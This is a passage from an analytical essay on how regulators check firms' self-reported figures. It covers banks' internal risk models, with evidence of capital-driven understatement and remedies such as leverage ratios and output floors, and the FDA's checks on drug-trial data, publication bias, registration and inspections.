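US regulators had seen evidence before the crisis that banks' credit models might reduce required capital too far. In October 2004 four agencies began a trial of Basel II, asking banks to calculate their requirements under the proposed rules. Total required capital would have fallen by roughly 15 per cent, and the median bank's by about a quarter.

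In November 2005, Donald Powell, chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises some banks, described the results to the Senate Banking Committee. The 26 banks had reported large reductions, and their requirements differed widely for what appeared to be identical risks. All the agencies considered the results unacceptable. FDIC staff later objected to the reductions on safety grounds.

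The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006) noted that the banks had taken part on a "best-efforts basis", and some of their systems were unfinished. A later international exercise found a smaller average reduction of 6.8 per cent for large banks in the G10 group of rich countries, according to Investment Executive. Still, the agencies did not have to wait for a bank to fail to discover the problem, because the American exercise let them compare many banks' estimates before the new rules took effect.

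The results also strengthened the case for keeping the US leverage ratio. Large banks objected that it ignored differences in risk and that many foreign competitors faced no equivalent. Its supporters, notably the FDIC, wanted a minimum that no model could reduce. At a leverage requirement of 4 per cent, a bank with $100 billion of assets needs $4 billion of capital, even if its model implies that $1.5 billion is enough. The agencies kept the ratio and proposed other safeguards, which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, discussed in a 2007 report on Basel II (GAO).

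A leverage ratio was not enough to keep a bank safe. Citigroup was subject to one and still needed a government rescue in 2008. After the crisis, the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* backed a leverage ratio alongside risk-based requirements.

### Deference among examiners

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to lead a review of its supervision of banks. Staff described a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks they supervised and hesitated to speak up. One recalled that within three weeks of starting the job, they saw regulatory capture set in.

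These interviews plausibly explain why supervisors might notice a weak model and do little about it. But they took place after the crisis, when deference was an obvious thing to regret, and they include no examples of particular models that examiners would otherwise have rejected. They also concern the New York Fed, which neither ran the SEC's programme nor supervised Northern Rock. At the SEC, the record of known problems without follow-up is stronger evidence of passivity, though the small staff running a voluntary programme may also have lacked the power to insist on changes.

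### Dishonest models, honest mistakes or weak rules

The inquiries contain little evidence that banks caused these failures by deliberately manipulating their models. UBS seems to have believed its figures, and Northern Rock's main problem was funding. Bear Stearns may have held too little capital against its loan to the hedge fund, but Kyle's criticism concerned how the bank applied the rules and did not establish that it intended to deceive.

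This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a bank can choose the more favorable of two defensible models, as in Colliard's theory, without leaving an incriminating email. The incentive problem also remains when mistakes are honest, since a bank has less reason to look for an error that lowers its capital requirement than for one that raises it.

UBS is the clearest case of shared error, because the bank, the rating agencies and the supervisor all underestimated how badly top-rated mortgage securities could perform. The ratings were especially damaging because they influenced both the models and the people who might have questioned them. Replacing a bank's model with a rule based on the same ratings would have preserved the mistake. But at Bear Stearns the supervisor had recognised important gaps in the models, so shared error is only part of the explanation.

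Thin liquidity explains the immediate collapse of Bear Stearns and Northern Rock better than any error in a capital model. Mayes suggested in *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode* that introducing Basel II may have distracted supervisors from liquidity. The rules were also lenient in ways unrelated to what banks reported. The SEC's programme had no leverage limit and assumed that banks could always borrow against good collateral.

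Like the 737 MAX files, these three cases cannot show how common the problem was. They also cannot show that stricter model reviews would have saved the banks, since a bank with better models might still have relied on fragile funding. Researchers can tell honest errors from strategic ones only by comparing many banks' estimates for similar borrowers, as later loan-level studies did.

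## Statistical studies: banks' risk estimates compared with outcomes

Researchers can test a bank's risk estimates over thousands of loans, though a single default cannot prove an estimate wrong. They can compare the estimates with the number of borrowers who defaulted, or with other banks' estimates for the same borrowers. Since Basel II, central banks have collected enough loan records for both comparisons.

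### From a default estimate to required capital

The Basel formula sets capital high enough to cover losses in a very bad year, of a kind that should occur about once in a thousand years. For a corporate loan, the Basel Committee starts from the bank's estimate of the borrower's probability of default within a year (PD) and calculates how high it would rise in such a year:

stressed PD = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)]

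capital = share lost in a default × (stressed PD − PD) × maturity adjustment

N is the normal distribution function and G is its inverse. R measures how strongly borrowers tend to default together, and the Committee sets it. The second line subtracts the ordinary PD because banks should use income and provisions to cover average losses, and need capital only for losses above the average.

For example, a bank might hold a $100 million loan with a maturity of 2.5 years and stand to lose 45 per cent of it in a default. If the bank estimates a PD of 1 per cent, the stressed PD is about 14 per cent. Subtracting the estimated PD leaves about 13 per cent, and 45 per cent of that is 5.9 per cent. Multiplying by the maturity adjustment of about 1.26 gives 7.4 per cent, or $7.4 million of capital. If the bank had estimated a PD of 0.5 per cent, it would need $5.6 million for the same loan.

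Regulators usually express the result as a risk weight. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* (2019) multiplies the capital figure by 12.5, the inverse of the 8 per cent minimum requirement. The weights below come from *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), a Basel II table.

| Bank's estimate of PD | Risk weight | Capital for a $100 million loan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 20% | $1.6 million |
| 0.1% | 30% | $2.4 million |
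| 0.5% | 70% | $5.6 million |
| 1% | 92% | $7.4 million |
| 4% | 140% | $11.2 million |
| 5% | 150% | $12.0 million |

Required capital rises fastest with the estimated probability of default for the safest borrowers. Lowering an estimate from 5 to 4 per cent cuts required capital by $0.8 million, less than half the cut from lowering it from 1 to 0.5 per cent. Safe borrowers also default least often, so a supervisor has the fewest defaults with which to test the estimates that affect capital most.

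### German loans under two sets of rules

When Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, supervisors had to approve each bank's models one portfolio at a time. For several years, a bank's estimated probability of default (PD) therefore determined the capital requirement for some of its loans but not others. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this delay to test whether banks estimated risk differently when the estimates determined their capital requirements. Their data covered loans of at least €1.5 million between 2008 and 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 large ones adopted internal models.

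For loans already under the new rules, these banks estimated an average probability of default of 1.8 per cent, but between 2.1 and 3.0 per cent of the loans defaulted each year. For loans that had not yet moved to the new rules, the average estimate was 2.6 per cent and the default rate was between 1.9 and 2.6 per cent. The period included both a downturn and a recovery, so an unexpected recession cannot explain the whole difference.

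The two groups might still have contained different kinds of borrowers. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at firms that had borrowed from two of these banks, where only one bank's estimate affected its capital. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower. Correcting this for the median borrower would raise required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

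The gap between banks' estimates and actual defaults was widest for the borrowers that banks rated safest. The table divides the loans covered by internal models into four equal groups.

| Bank's estimate of PD | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 lent, using estimates | Capital per €100 lent, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
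| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

By a rough calculation, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76 per cent) more capital for the parts of these loans not covered by collateral.

Honest banks could also produce this pattern. If several banks assess a firm, the one with the most optimistic model may offer the cheapest loan and win the business. Only that bank's estimate then enters the records, so recorded estimates would be too low even if no bank had deliberately lowered its own. Behn and colleagues could not rule this out, but they found that banks charged higher interest on the loans under internal models, even to the same firm. A bank that believed those loans were safer would be unlikely to charge more. However, the researchers had to infer interest rates from repayments and company accounts, and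 could do so for only a small part of the sample.

Other results point to incentives. Banks with less capital reported lower PDs for the same firm. PDs were also understated more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009. But banks did not lower their estimates when an existing loan moved to the new rules, where a supervisor would easily have noticed the change. Behn and colleagues did not accuse the banks of fraud, but suspected that they had instead left unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts about a firm's managers, out of their estimates for new loans.

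One weakness of the comparison between banks is that they submitted estimates for the waiting loans as part of getting their models approved, so they had a reason to look careful. That incentive could exaggerate the 22 to 29 per cent gap, but it would not explain why defaults exceeded the estimates for loans already under the new rules.

### Different banks' estimates for the same loan

In the United States, groups of banks often share a large corporate loan, and the biggest banks report their own risk estimates for it to regulators. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared 15 banks' estimates, using 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. The banks should have roughly agreed on each borrower's probability of default (PD), because it does not depend on which bank is lending. But one bank's PD estimates averaged 25 per cent below the median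 for the same loan, and another's averaged 69 per cent above it.

Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with estimated probabilities of default about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, these estimates differed by as much as one percentage point between weakly and strongly capitalised banks, enough to change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by a third.

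Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time and found that its risk estimates tended to fall relative to other banks' when its own capital ratio fell, which suggests that low-capital banks are not simply optimists. Nor do they seem to be just joining the loans they consider unusually safe, because the pattern was even stronger for newly made loans among the banks that had arranged them, which have less freedom to stay out. It was also stronger for private companies, where there is less public information to check a bank's estimates against. The estimates of low-capital banks were worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged.

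The study did not compare estimates with defaults, so it cannot show which banks were right. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, so their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements, although they already had a reason to develop favourable models.

The German and American studies differ on which loans give banks the strongest incentive to underreport risk. Behn and colleagues expected the most underreporting for safe borrowers, because a small reduction in PD saves the most capital there. Plosser and Santos expected a stronger effect for risky borrowers, because a bank must cut their PDs further to save the same amount. Both teams found what they expected. Both results may be true, since one study measured the size of the gap and the other measured how strongly the gap depended on a bank's capital. But either result is weaker evidence for the incentive theory if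 the theory can explain both.

Some disagreement between banks is surely honest. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues found that when banks reported different probabilities of default for the same loan, the differences were linked to the banks' credit models and private information as well as to their incentives.

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared more than 100 major banks across countries and found that most of the variation in their risk weights arose because they held different assets, as the rules intend. The Committee then asked 32 banks to assess the same governments, banks and companies. They largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky each one was. If every bank had a true capital ratio of 10 per cent, these differences could lead outliers to report ratios as low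 as 8 or as high as 12 per cent, though most banks fell within a narrower range. Estimates varied least for companies and most for governments, perhaps because governments default so rarely that banks have little data on defaults.

In a similar exercise for trading risks, described in its *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)*, the Basel Committee had 15 banks assess the same hypothetical portfolios. Such exercises rule out differences in what banks own as a reason for differing estimates, but an outlier may still be gaming the rules, using poor data or following a lenient national supervisor. The Committee found that supervisors' practices accounted for some of the variation.

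### Trading losses that exceeded reported risk

Banks' daily forecasts of trading risk are easier to check. If a bank accurately estimates its one-day value at risk at 99 per cent confidence, its losses should exceed the estimate on about one trading day in a hundred, however risky its portfolio. Regulators call such a day an exception. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted exceptions at 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013, using 497 quarterly observations.

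Accurate models would have produced 0.63 exceptions per bank each quarter. The overall average was close to this, at 0.54, but the rate rose from 0.09 in 2002–2006 to 1.52 in 2007–2009.

Markets moved so sharply during the crisis that models failed even at banks that estimated their risk honestly. To allow for this, Begley and colleagues adjusted for conditions in each quarter and for each bank's usual number of exceptions. When a bank's equity capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter. The banks that lost capital might also have had the models that were least accurate in the crisis, so the researchers looked for a point where incentives changed abruptly but the quality of models should not have.

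Begley and colleagues used the penalty for exceptions to test whether incentives affect banks' risk estimates. According to their presentation, regulators multiply a bank's ten-day value at risk by 3 if it has had up to four exceptions in the past year. The multiplier jumps to 3.4 at the fifth exception and reaches 4 at the tenth. A bank with four exceptions therefore has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank with five already faces much of the increase. Banks just above this threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. This is good evidence that incentives mattered, though a bank with five exceptions may also have a slightly worse model than one with four.

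The penalty is also fairly mild. Suppose a bank's true ten-day value at risk is $100 million but it reports $80 million. If its gains and losses follow a normal distribution, it should have about eight exceptions a year instead of two or three. Eight exceptions raise the multiplier to 3.75, so the bank must hold 3.75 × $80 million, or $300 million, which is what an honest bank would have held. The penalty only cancels the saving from underreporting, and it starts after the bank has already benefited for a while.

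### Comparing banks and inspecting their models

In all three academic studies, banks short of capital reported less risk, which is hard to explain by honest error alone. None of the studies can show how much of the understatement was deliberate. Intent may not matter much to a supervisor, because the missing capital is the same either way, but the remedy may differ.

Supervisors can find errors of both kinds with little effort by comparing banks' estimates for the same borrowers. Behn and colleagues pointed out that supervisors usually examine models one at a time, which leaves too few defaults to prove that any one model is wrong. They also found less underreporting for firms with a public credit rating, which supervisors can compare with the bank's estimate. This evidence is weak because only 0.1 per cent of the firms had such a rating.

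Comparing banks' estimates with one another risks making them more alike without making them more accurate. Plosser and Santos warned that banks might report what they expect other banks to report. If every bank lowered its estimates by a third, no bank would be an outlier.

Inspectors can look for problems that a comparison of estimates with outcomes misses. According to *Loss underreporting and the auditing role of bank exams*, banks were more likely to understate their losses when they were performing badly, and supervisors' examinations led banks to restate their accounts. But those losses had already happened, and inspectors will find it harder to show that a forecast of future losses is too low.

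Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank (ECB) carried out 200 on-site investigations of internal models at 65 banks. It reported that the review had increased risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12 per cent for the models concerned, which equates to about €22 billion of capital at the 8 per cent minimum. Supervisors had already approved these models, so the initial approvals had missed substantial problems. The increase does not show how much of the shortfall was strategic, because inspectors also corrected poor data and honest mistakes. A higher capital requirement also does not prove that a model has improved. Haselmann, Singla and Vig found that models became less informative under the ECB's supervision.

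### Stress tests on the supervisor's own models

The Federal Reserve relies less on banks' models. Each year it uses its own models to estimate what large banks would lose in a severe recession, and since 2020 the results have helped determine how much capital each bank must hold. A bank therefore cannot lower this part of its requirement by choosing an optimistic model. The bank still supplies the loan data, so the test protects less against misreported loans.

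The Federal Reserve long kept the details of its models secret, partly to stop banks from tailoring their portfolios to them. Banking groups sued in December 2024, arguing that the process was not open enough, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models and inviting comments on them. Disclosure would let outsiders find mistakes, but it would also help banks find assets whose risks the models understate. Behn and colleagues had a similar reason to doubt that supervisors' models would solve the problem they had found. Once a model determines how much capital banks must hold, banks change what they do, and the model becomes less accurate. A mistake in a supervisor's model also affects every bank at once.

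### The leverage ratio and riskier assets

The leverage ratio, which does not use risk estimates, has a fairly good record as a warning sign. In a 2012 speech, Haldane compared about 100 large banks at the end of 2006. Their leverage ratios were better than their risk-based ratios at distinguishing the banks that later failed from those that survived. However, many of these banks faced no leverage limit at the time, and the ratio may predict less well once banks have to run their business to meet one.

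The main objection to the leverage ratio is that it ignores risk, and so rewards banks for taking more of it. Suppose a bank must hold capital equal to at least 3 per cent of its total assets and at least 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. If its average risk weight is 25 per cent, the risk-based rule requires only 2 per cent of total assets, so the leverage ratio sets the bank's minimum. The bank can then replace safe assets with riskier, better-paying ones until its average risk weight reaches 37.5 per cent, without needing more capital.

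Banks do take on riskier assets when a leverage ratio constrains them, but the effect seems modest. *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Choi, Holcomb and Morgan, 2018) found that American banks constrained by a new leverage rule moved into riskier assets than other banks did, but that their overall risk did not increase. *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-taking and Bank Stability* (Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang, 2017) found that European banks took slightly more risk under a leverage ratio, and that the additional capital more than offset it. These findings are more encouraging than Colliard's theoretical warning that a leverage ratio could backfire.

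Risk-based rules can also lead banks to take more of the risks that their models understate. After the German reform, banks that adopted internal models increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to other banks. They increased it most to firms with low estimated probabilities of default, the firms whose risk they understated most.

The EU has required a leverage ratio of at least 3 per cent since 2021. In April 2026 the United States relaxed an additional leverage requirement for its largest banks, partly because the requirement discouraged them from holding and trading safe government bonds.

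### The output floor

The output floor lets banks keep their models but limits how much the models can lower their capital requirements. Basel II included temporary floors, which the Basel Committee set at 95, 90 and then 80 per cent of the requirement under the older rules. In 2017 the Committee agreed on a permanent floor. A bank's total risk-weighted assets must now be at least 72.5 per cent of what they would be under the standardised approach, in which regulators set the risk weights.

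Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standardised approach and $60 billion under its own models. At 8 per cent, the lower figure would require $4.8 billion of capital. The floor raises the bank's risk-weighted assets to $72.5 billion and its required capital to $5.8 billion, so it gains nothing from making its models more optimistic. But if honest estimates gave $90 billion, the bank could still understate its risk to bring the figure down to $72.5 billion and cut its required capital by 19 per cent.

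The floor applies to the bank as a whole, so a bank can offset a very low estimate in one portfolio with a cautious one in another. The Committee also set minimums for individual estimates, raising the lowest PD that a bank may use for a company from 0.03 to 0.05 per cent. This would have made little difference to the safest group of German loans, for which banks reported an average PD of 0.06 per cent but the actual default rate was 0.53 per cent.

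The EU began phasing in the output floor in January 2025. The floor is 55 per cent in 2026 and will reach 72.5 per cent in 2030, so it does not yet affect the bank in the example, which is at 60 per cent. Until the end of 2032, EU banks calculating the floor may also use a risk weight of 65 per cent instead of 100 per cent for a company without a public rating if they estimate its PD at no more than 0.5 per cent. For these loans, the limit on the bank's models therefore depends partly on the bank's own estimate.

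American law has been stricter since 2010. Large banks that use internal models must also meet the standardised requirements in full, so their models can raise required capital above the standardised level but not reduce it below. In July 2023 US regulators proposed to stop using banks' own credit-risk models for capital requirements. They did not adopt the proposal, and began work on a less demanding version after banks objected to the increase in capital it would have required.

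## Statistical studies: drug trial results and the FDA's checks on them

A drug's sponsor can mislead a regulator by analysing a trial in several defensible ways and submitting the most flattering result, much as a bank can with several risk models. The FDA's main protection is that the sponsor sends it a protocol, which names the main outcome the researchers will measure, before there are any results to choose from. The sponsor must later report the results of every mid-stage and late-stage trial of the drug. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, point out that a sponsor therefore cannot easily hide a failed trial or swap the planned outcome for one that turned out better.

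Public registers give doctors and outside researchers a weaker version of this protection. The largest, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Since 2005 many leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless its researchers registered it before enrolling the first patient. A 2007 law also requires many sponsors to register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and to post results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome.

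The register has gaps. Decker and Ottaviani note in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (2023) that an entry need not include a full analysis plan and that researchers can edit it at any time, though the site keeps earlier versions. Turner and colleagues reported that the government had left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected. The share of published trials that were registered at all rose from 25 per cent in 2005 to only 52 per cent in 2015, according to *Registration of published randomized trials*.

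Other regulators lack some of the FDA's checks. Most do not routinely obtain patient-level data, and Canada's regulator also does not routinely consult an outside committee. But Canada and the EU publish much of the clinical data that sponsors give them, and the FDA is less open. Demasi described a lawsuit in which researchers sought the data behind the approval of Pfizer's covid-19 vaccine. The FDA offered to release 500 pages a month, which would have taken about 75 years, but a judge gave it eight months to release the data.

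### Antidepressant trials in FDA files and in journals

Sponsors must report all their trials to the FDA, so researchers can use the agency's files to find what journals omit. In a 2008 study, Turner's team compared the files with journal articles for 12 antidepressants. They later did the same for four newer ones, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
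|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Unsuccessful trials that journals reported as unsuccessful | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Average benefit over placebo, FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average benefit over placebo, journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The journals overstated the drugs' benefits, measured in standard deviations, by about a third for the older drugs and a fifth for the newer ones. They published nearly all the successful trials, but most of the others either went unpublished or were presented as successes.

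Vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, had seven trials. Journals published the two that succeeded and none of the five that failed. The sponsor of another drug, desvenlafaxine, combined two failed trials in one article and changed how it accounted for patients who dropped out. The abstract highlighted a significant benefit, while the fifth page of the results reported that each trial had failed on its own. Turner and colleagues pooled the same two trials using the original method and found no significant benefit.

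For the newer drugs, the gap between FDA files and journals disappears if the comparison includes only doses that the FDA clearly approved. But the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials, so this comparison leaves out many of the disappointing results that a sponsor would want to bury.

The FDA knew about all seven vilazodone trials and approved the drug anyway, because it generally looks for two successes and sets no fixed limit on failures. A useless drug has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two trials out of two, but about a 1 in 80 chance of passing at least two out of seven. Complete data are less useful to a regulator whose rule for approval gives little weight to failures. In the FDA's defence, about half the trials of the older antidepressants failed too, and a drug with a modest effect will often fail to beat placebo by a clear margin.

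### Trials paid for by the manufacturer

Publication is only one way a company might influence the evidence. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of 75 papers, found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If 50 of every 100 other studies reported favourable results, about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies would.

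The industry studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias, and did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. The review does not show how much of the gap is distortion, because companies may simply invest in drugs that are more likely to work.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials that tested the same pair of psychiatric drugs but had different funders. For example, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that only Effexor's manufacturer paid for, but in one of the three with other funding. Across the whole study, a drug looked 49 per cent more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial.

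Differences in dose, trial length and patient type explained almost none of this effect, though the estimate was imprecise and Oostrom could not observe every feature of the trials. Selective publication explained much more. It would account for about 90 per cent of the effect if researchers left three trials unpublished for every one that Oostrom found, but that figure depends on strong assumptions about what the missing trials would show.

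This is fairly reassuring for the FDA, because most of the distortion seems to enter between the end of a trial and its publication, and the agency does not rely on journals for its data. But most of Oostrom's trials took place after approval, when sponsors were marketing the drugs, so they are an imperfect guide to the trials the FDA uses to decide whether to approve a drug in the first place.

### Did registration make results more honest?

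Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large, government-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials (8 per cent). Researchers had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. In 12 of the later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so they might have claimed success in nearly half of those 25 trials if they could have chosen the main outcome afterwards.

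Registration coincides exactly with the change of period, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin showed that researchers had not switched from placebos to tougher comparisons. It is harder to rule out that heart treatment had already improved so much that new drugs had less to add. The timing also fits the registration theory poorly, because 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when the register did not yet exist. Their researchers must have registered them partway through, which could still have committed them to an outcome before they saw the results but cannot have influenced the original design.

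Decker and Ottaviani studied a much larger sample of 4,810 drug trials from the stages before approval. By convention, a result is statistically significant if a useless drug would produce a result at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. If nobody selects results, those that just pass this threshold should be about as common as those that just miss it. The number of results for the main outcome jumped just past the threshold in trials that researchers registered late, but not in trials that they registered before the start.

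The difference remained when Decker and Ottaviani compared trials by the same sponsor, so differences in honesty between companies do not fully explain it. They found no jump for secondary outcomes, where a sponsor has less to gain. However, a company may register early the trials it plans to run most carefully, so registration may not account for the whole difference. Oostrom's results also suggest that registration helps, since the advantage of sponsored drugs shrank after journals began to require it, but rules and attitudes on publishing results were changing at the same time.

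### Inspecting trial sites

A doctor can invent patients even in a registered trial. To catch this, FDA inspectors visit hospitals and clinics and compare the medical records there with the data the doctor sent to the sponsor. They also check that patients gave consent and that the doctor followed the protocol. When they find serious violations, the FDA typically excludes the site's data from its analysis. It may also disqualify the doctor from further research, and prosecutors can bring charges.

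Other doctors rarely learn of the problems that FDA inspectors find in drug trials. *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Seife, 2015) covers 57 published trials in which inspectors had found serious problems at one or more sites, including false information in 22 of the trials. Only three of the 78 articles published on these trials mentioned the problems. For 59 of the articles, the inspection had ended at least six months before publication. Seife found no later corrections.

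In one trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban, the FDA found serious violations at 8 of the 16 sites it inspected, including the systematic discarding of medical records. The agency judged the whole trial unreliable, but the journal article did not disclose this. In another case, a researcher went to prison after falsifying laboratory results to hide a cancer patient's poor kidney and liver function. The first dose of the trial treatment killed the patient. Articles on the trial did not mention the episode.

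Seife's 57 trials show that the FDA knew more than doctors about the sites it visited. They do not give a rate of misconduct, because the FDA had blacked out so much of its paperwork that most of the affected trials were impossible to identify. The FDA also visits few sites. In 2007 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services estimated that it had inspected about 1 per cent of trial sites between 2000 and 2005. At that rate, even if inspectors never missed anything, a fine would deter a dishonest doctor only if it exceeded about 100 times the gain from cheating. The odds of inspection are higher at riskier sites, because the FDA chooses sites according to risk. However, *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* (McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney, 2025) confirms that the agency typically picks only a few sites for each application.

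The number of inspections has also varied widely. GAO's *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) reports 976 in fiscal year 2017 and 537 in 2022. FDA officials blamed the drop on the pandemic and a shortage of inspectors. The agency had about 100 inspectors for this work. Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends*, which uses a broader count, shows the total back above 1,000 in 2024 and 2025.

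McGuire and colleagues, who work at the FDA, found that only 9 of 2,836 routine inspections between 2017 and 2023 (0.3 per cent) received the most serious rating. GAO's figure for 2012 to 2020 was 3 per cent, but it included inspections that followed complaints. Rates this low could mean that most trials are clean or that the FDA grades leniently. Inspectors had recommended the most serious rating 26 times, and headquarters staff kept it in eight of those cases. Some inspectors told GAO that such downgrades frustrated them. The FDA says headquarters staff have the detailed knowledge of the drug and the trial needed to judge a violation, which a visiting inspector may lack. Nobody has re-examined a sample of the downgraded cases to see who was right.

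A doctor who invents data usually deceives the sponsor as well as the FDA, so sponsors have their own reason to monitor sites. That reason weakens when the suspect data help the drug. In a large trial of apixaban, another anticoagulant, a site in China had apparently altered patient records. Without that site's patients, the trial no longer showed a statistically significant reduction in deaths. The FDA debated whether to let the manufacturer claim that the drug reduced deaths, but the debate did not appear in the medical literature.

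### Re-analysis and outside advisers

An inspector can establish that the numbers are genuine but not that they support the sponsor's conclusion, so FDA statisticians check that using the patient-level data. *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data* (Craven, 2025) describes three cancer drugs for which the agency's analysis found problems that journal articles had left out or not made clear. With olaparib, reviewers saw signs that some men with prostate cancer who lacked a particular genetic mutation did worse, and the FDA limited approval to men who had the mutation. With sotorasib, reviewers found that the doctors running the trial had read scans in a way that favoured the drug. The third treatment, a cell therapy, was associated with more early deaths.

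Researchers chose these cases for comparison because they were revealing, so the cases show what re-analysis can find but not how often it finds it. Re-analysis can also miss harms that become clear only after approval, such as the heart attacks linked to the painkiller Vioxx.

In difficult cases the FDA may also put the evidence to a committee of outside experts, who question the company and the agency's staff in public and then usually vote. A 2023 study, cited in KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*, found that the agency followed 97 per cent of votes for approval but only 67 per cent of votes against. Its approval of Aduhelm against its advisers' advice was therefore less unusual than the outcry suggested.

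The advisers are not always independent. Demasi cited a study of 15 years of meetings, which found that members with financial ties only to the company under review were more likely to vote for its product. The FDA can grant waivers that let members with such ties take part.

### Fees, deadlines and pressure on reviewers

Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees to help cover the cost of reviewing their applications. The annual total grew from about $29 million in 1993 to $884 million in 2016. In return the agency works to deadlines, and the industry helps to renegotiate the terms each time Congress renews the arrangement. Demasi's figures allow a rough comparison with other regulators:

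| Regulator | Share of budget from industry | Share of decisions that approved a new medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 50.5% | 83% |
| United States | 65% | 69% |
| United Kingdom | 86% | 98.5% |
| European Union | 89% | 88% |
| Australia | 96% | 94% |

The two regulators that depend least on fees also approve the smallest shares of applications. But five agencies are too few to prove that fees affect approvals, and they may count withdrawn applications differently. The American approval figure also covers only the FDA's main drug centre. A company pays the fee when it applies, whatever the decision, so the FDA earns no more by approving a drug.

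Deadlines are a more plausible source of pressure. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. Joel Lexchin, a drug policy researcher whom Demasi interviewed, suggested that reviewers may have feared losing fee income if they were late. FDA staff disputed the study's data in the same journal. The pattern could also arise without any rushing, because drugs with doubtful safety may take longer to review and so be approved closer to the deadline. *Written Testimony of Reshma Ramachandran* (2025) cites a later study of drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 that also linked near-deadline decisions to safety problems. Longer reviews of doubtful drugs could explain that result too.

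Surveys of FDA staff give more direct evidence of pressure. When the health department's inspector general surveyed drug reviewers in 2002, 18 per cent of those who replied said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations about it. In a 2006 survey by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, a similar share of FDA scientists said that someone had asked them to alter or leave out technical information for non-scientific reasons. Only about one in six scientists replied to the second survey, and those with grievances may have been more likely to reply. Both surveys are also two decades old.

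Craven (2026), in *Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors*, reported on a review by Robin Forrest of the London School of Economics and colleagues, who found only 15 empirical studies of such influences published between 1990 and 2025. Two-thirds of the studies used the speed of approval to judge the quality of the decision, which is a poor measure because a fast approval may be a good one. Media attention and wealthy patient groups were associated with faster approvals, but findings on whether a company's reputation mattered conflicted. Forrest and colleagues also concluded that when the FDA departs from its advisers, it is usually more cautious than they are, which is hard to reconcile with the voting figures above. They thought the results were mixed probably because informal influence is hard to measure, not because it is absent.

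### Fewer meetings and fewer trials

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency wanted to stop holding advisory committee meetings on individual drugs. It had held seven advisory committee meetings since January, compared with 22 in the same period of 2024. Tidmarsh called the meetings redundant because the FDA had begun publishing its letters explaining why it rejected drugs. It released 89 letters that month and promised to publish new ones as it sent them.

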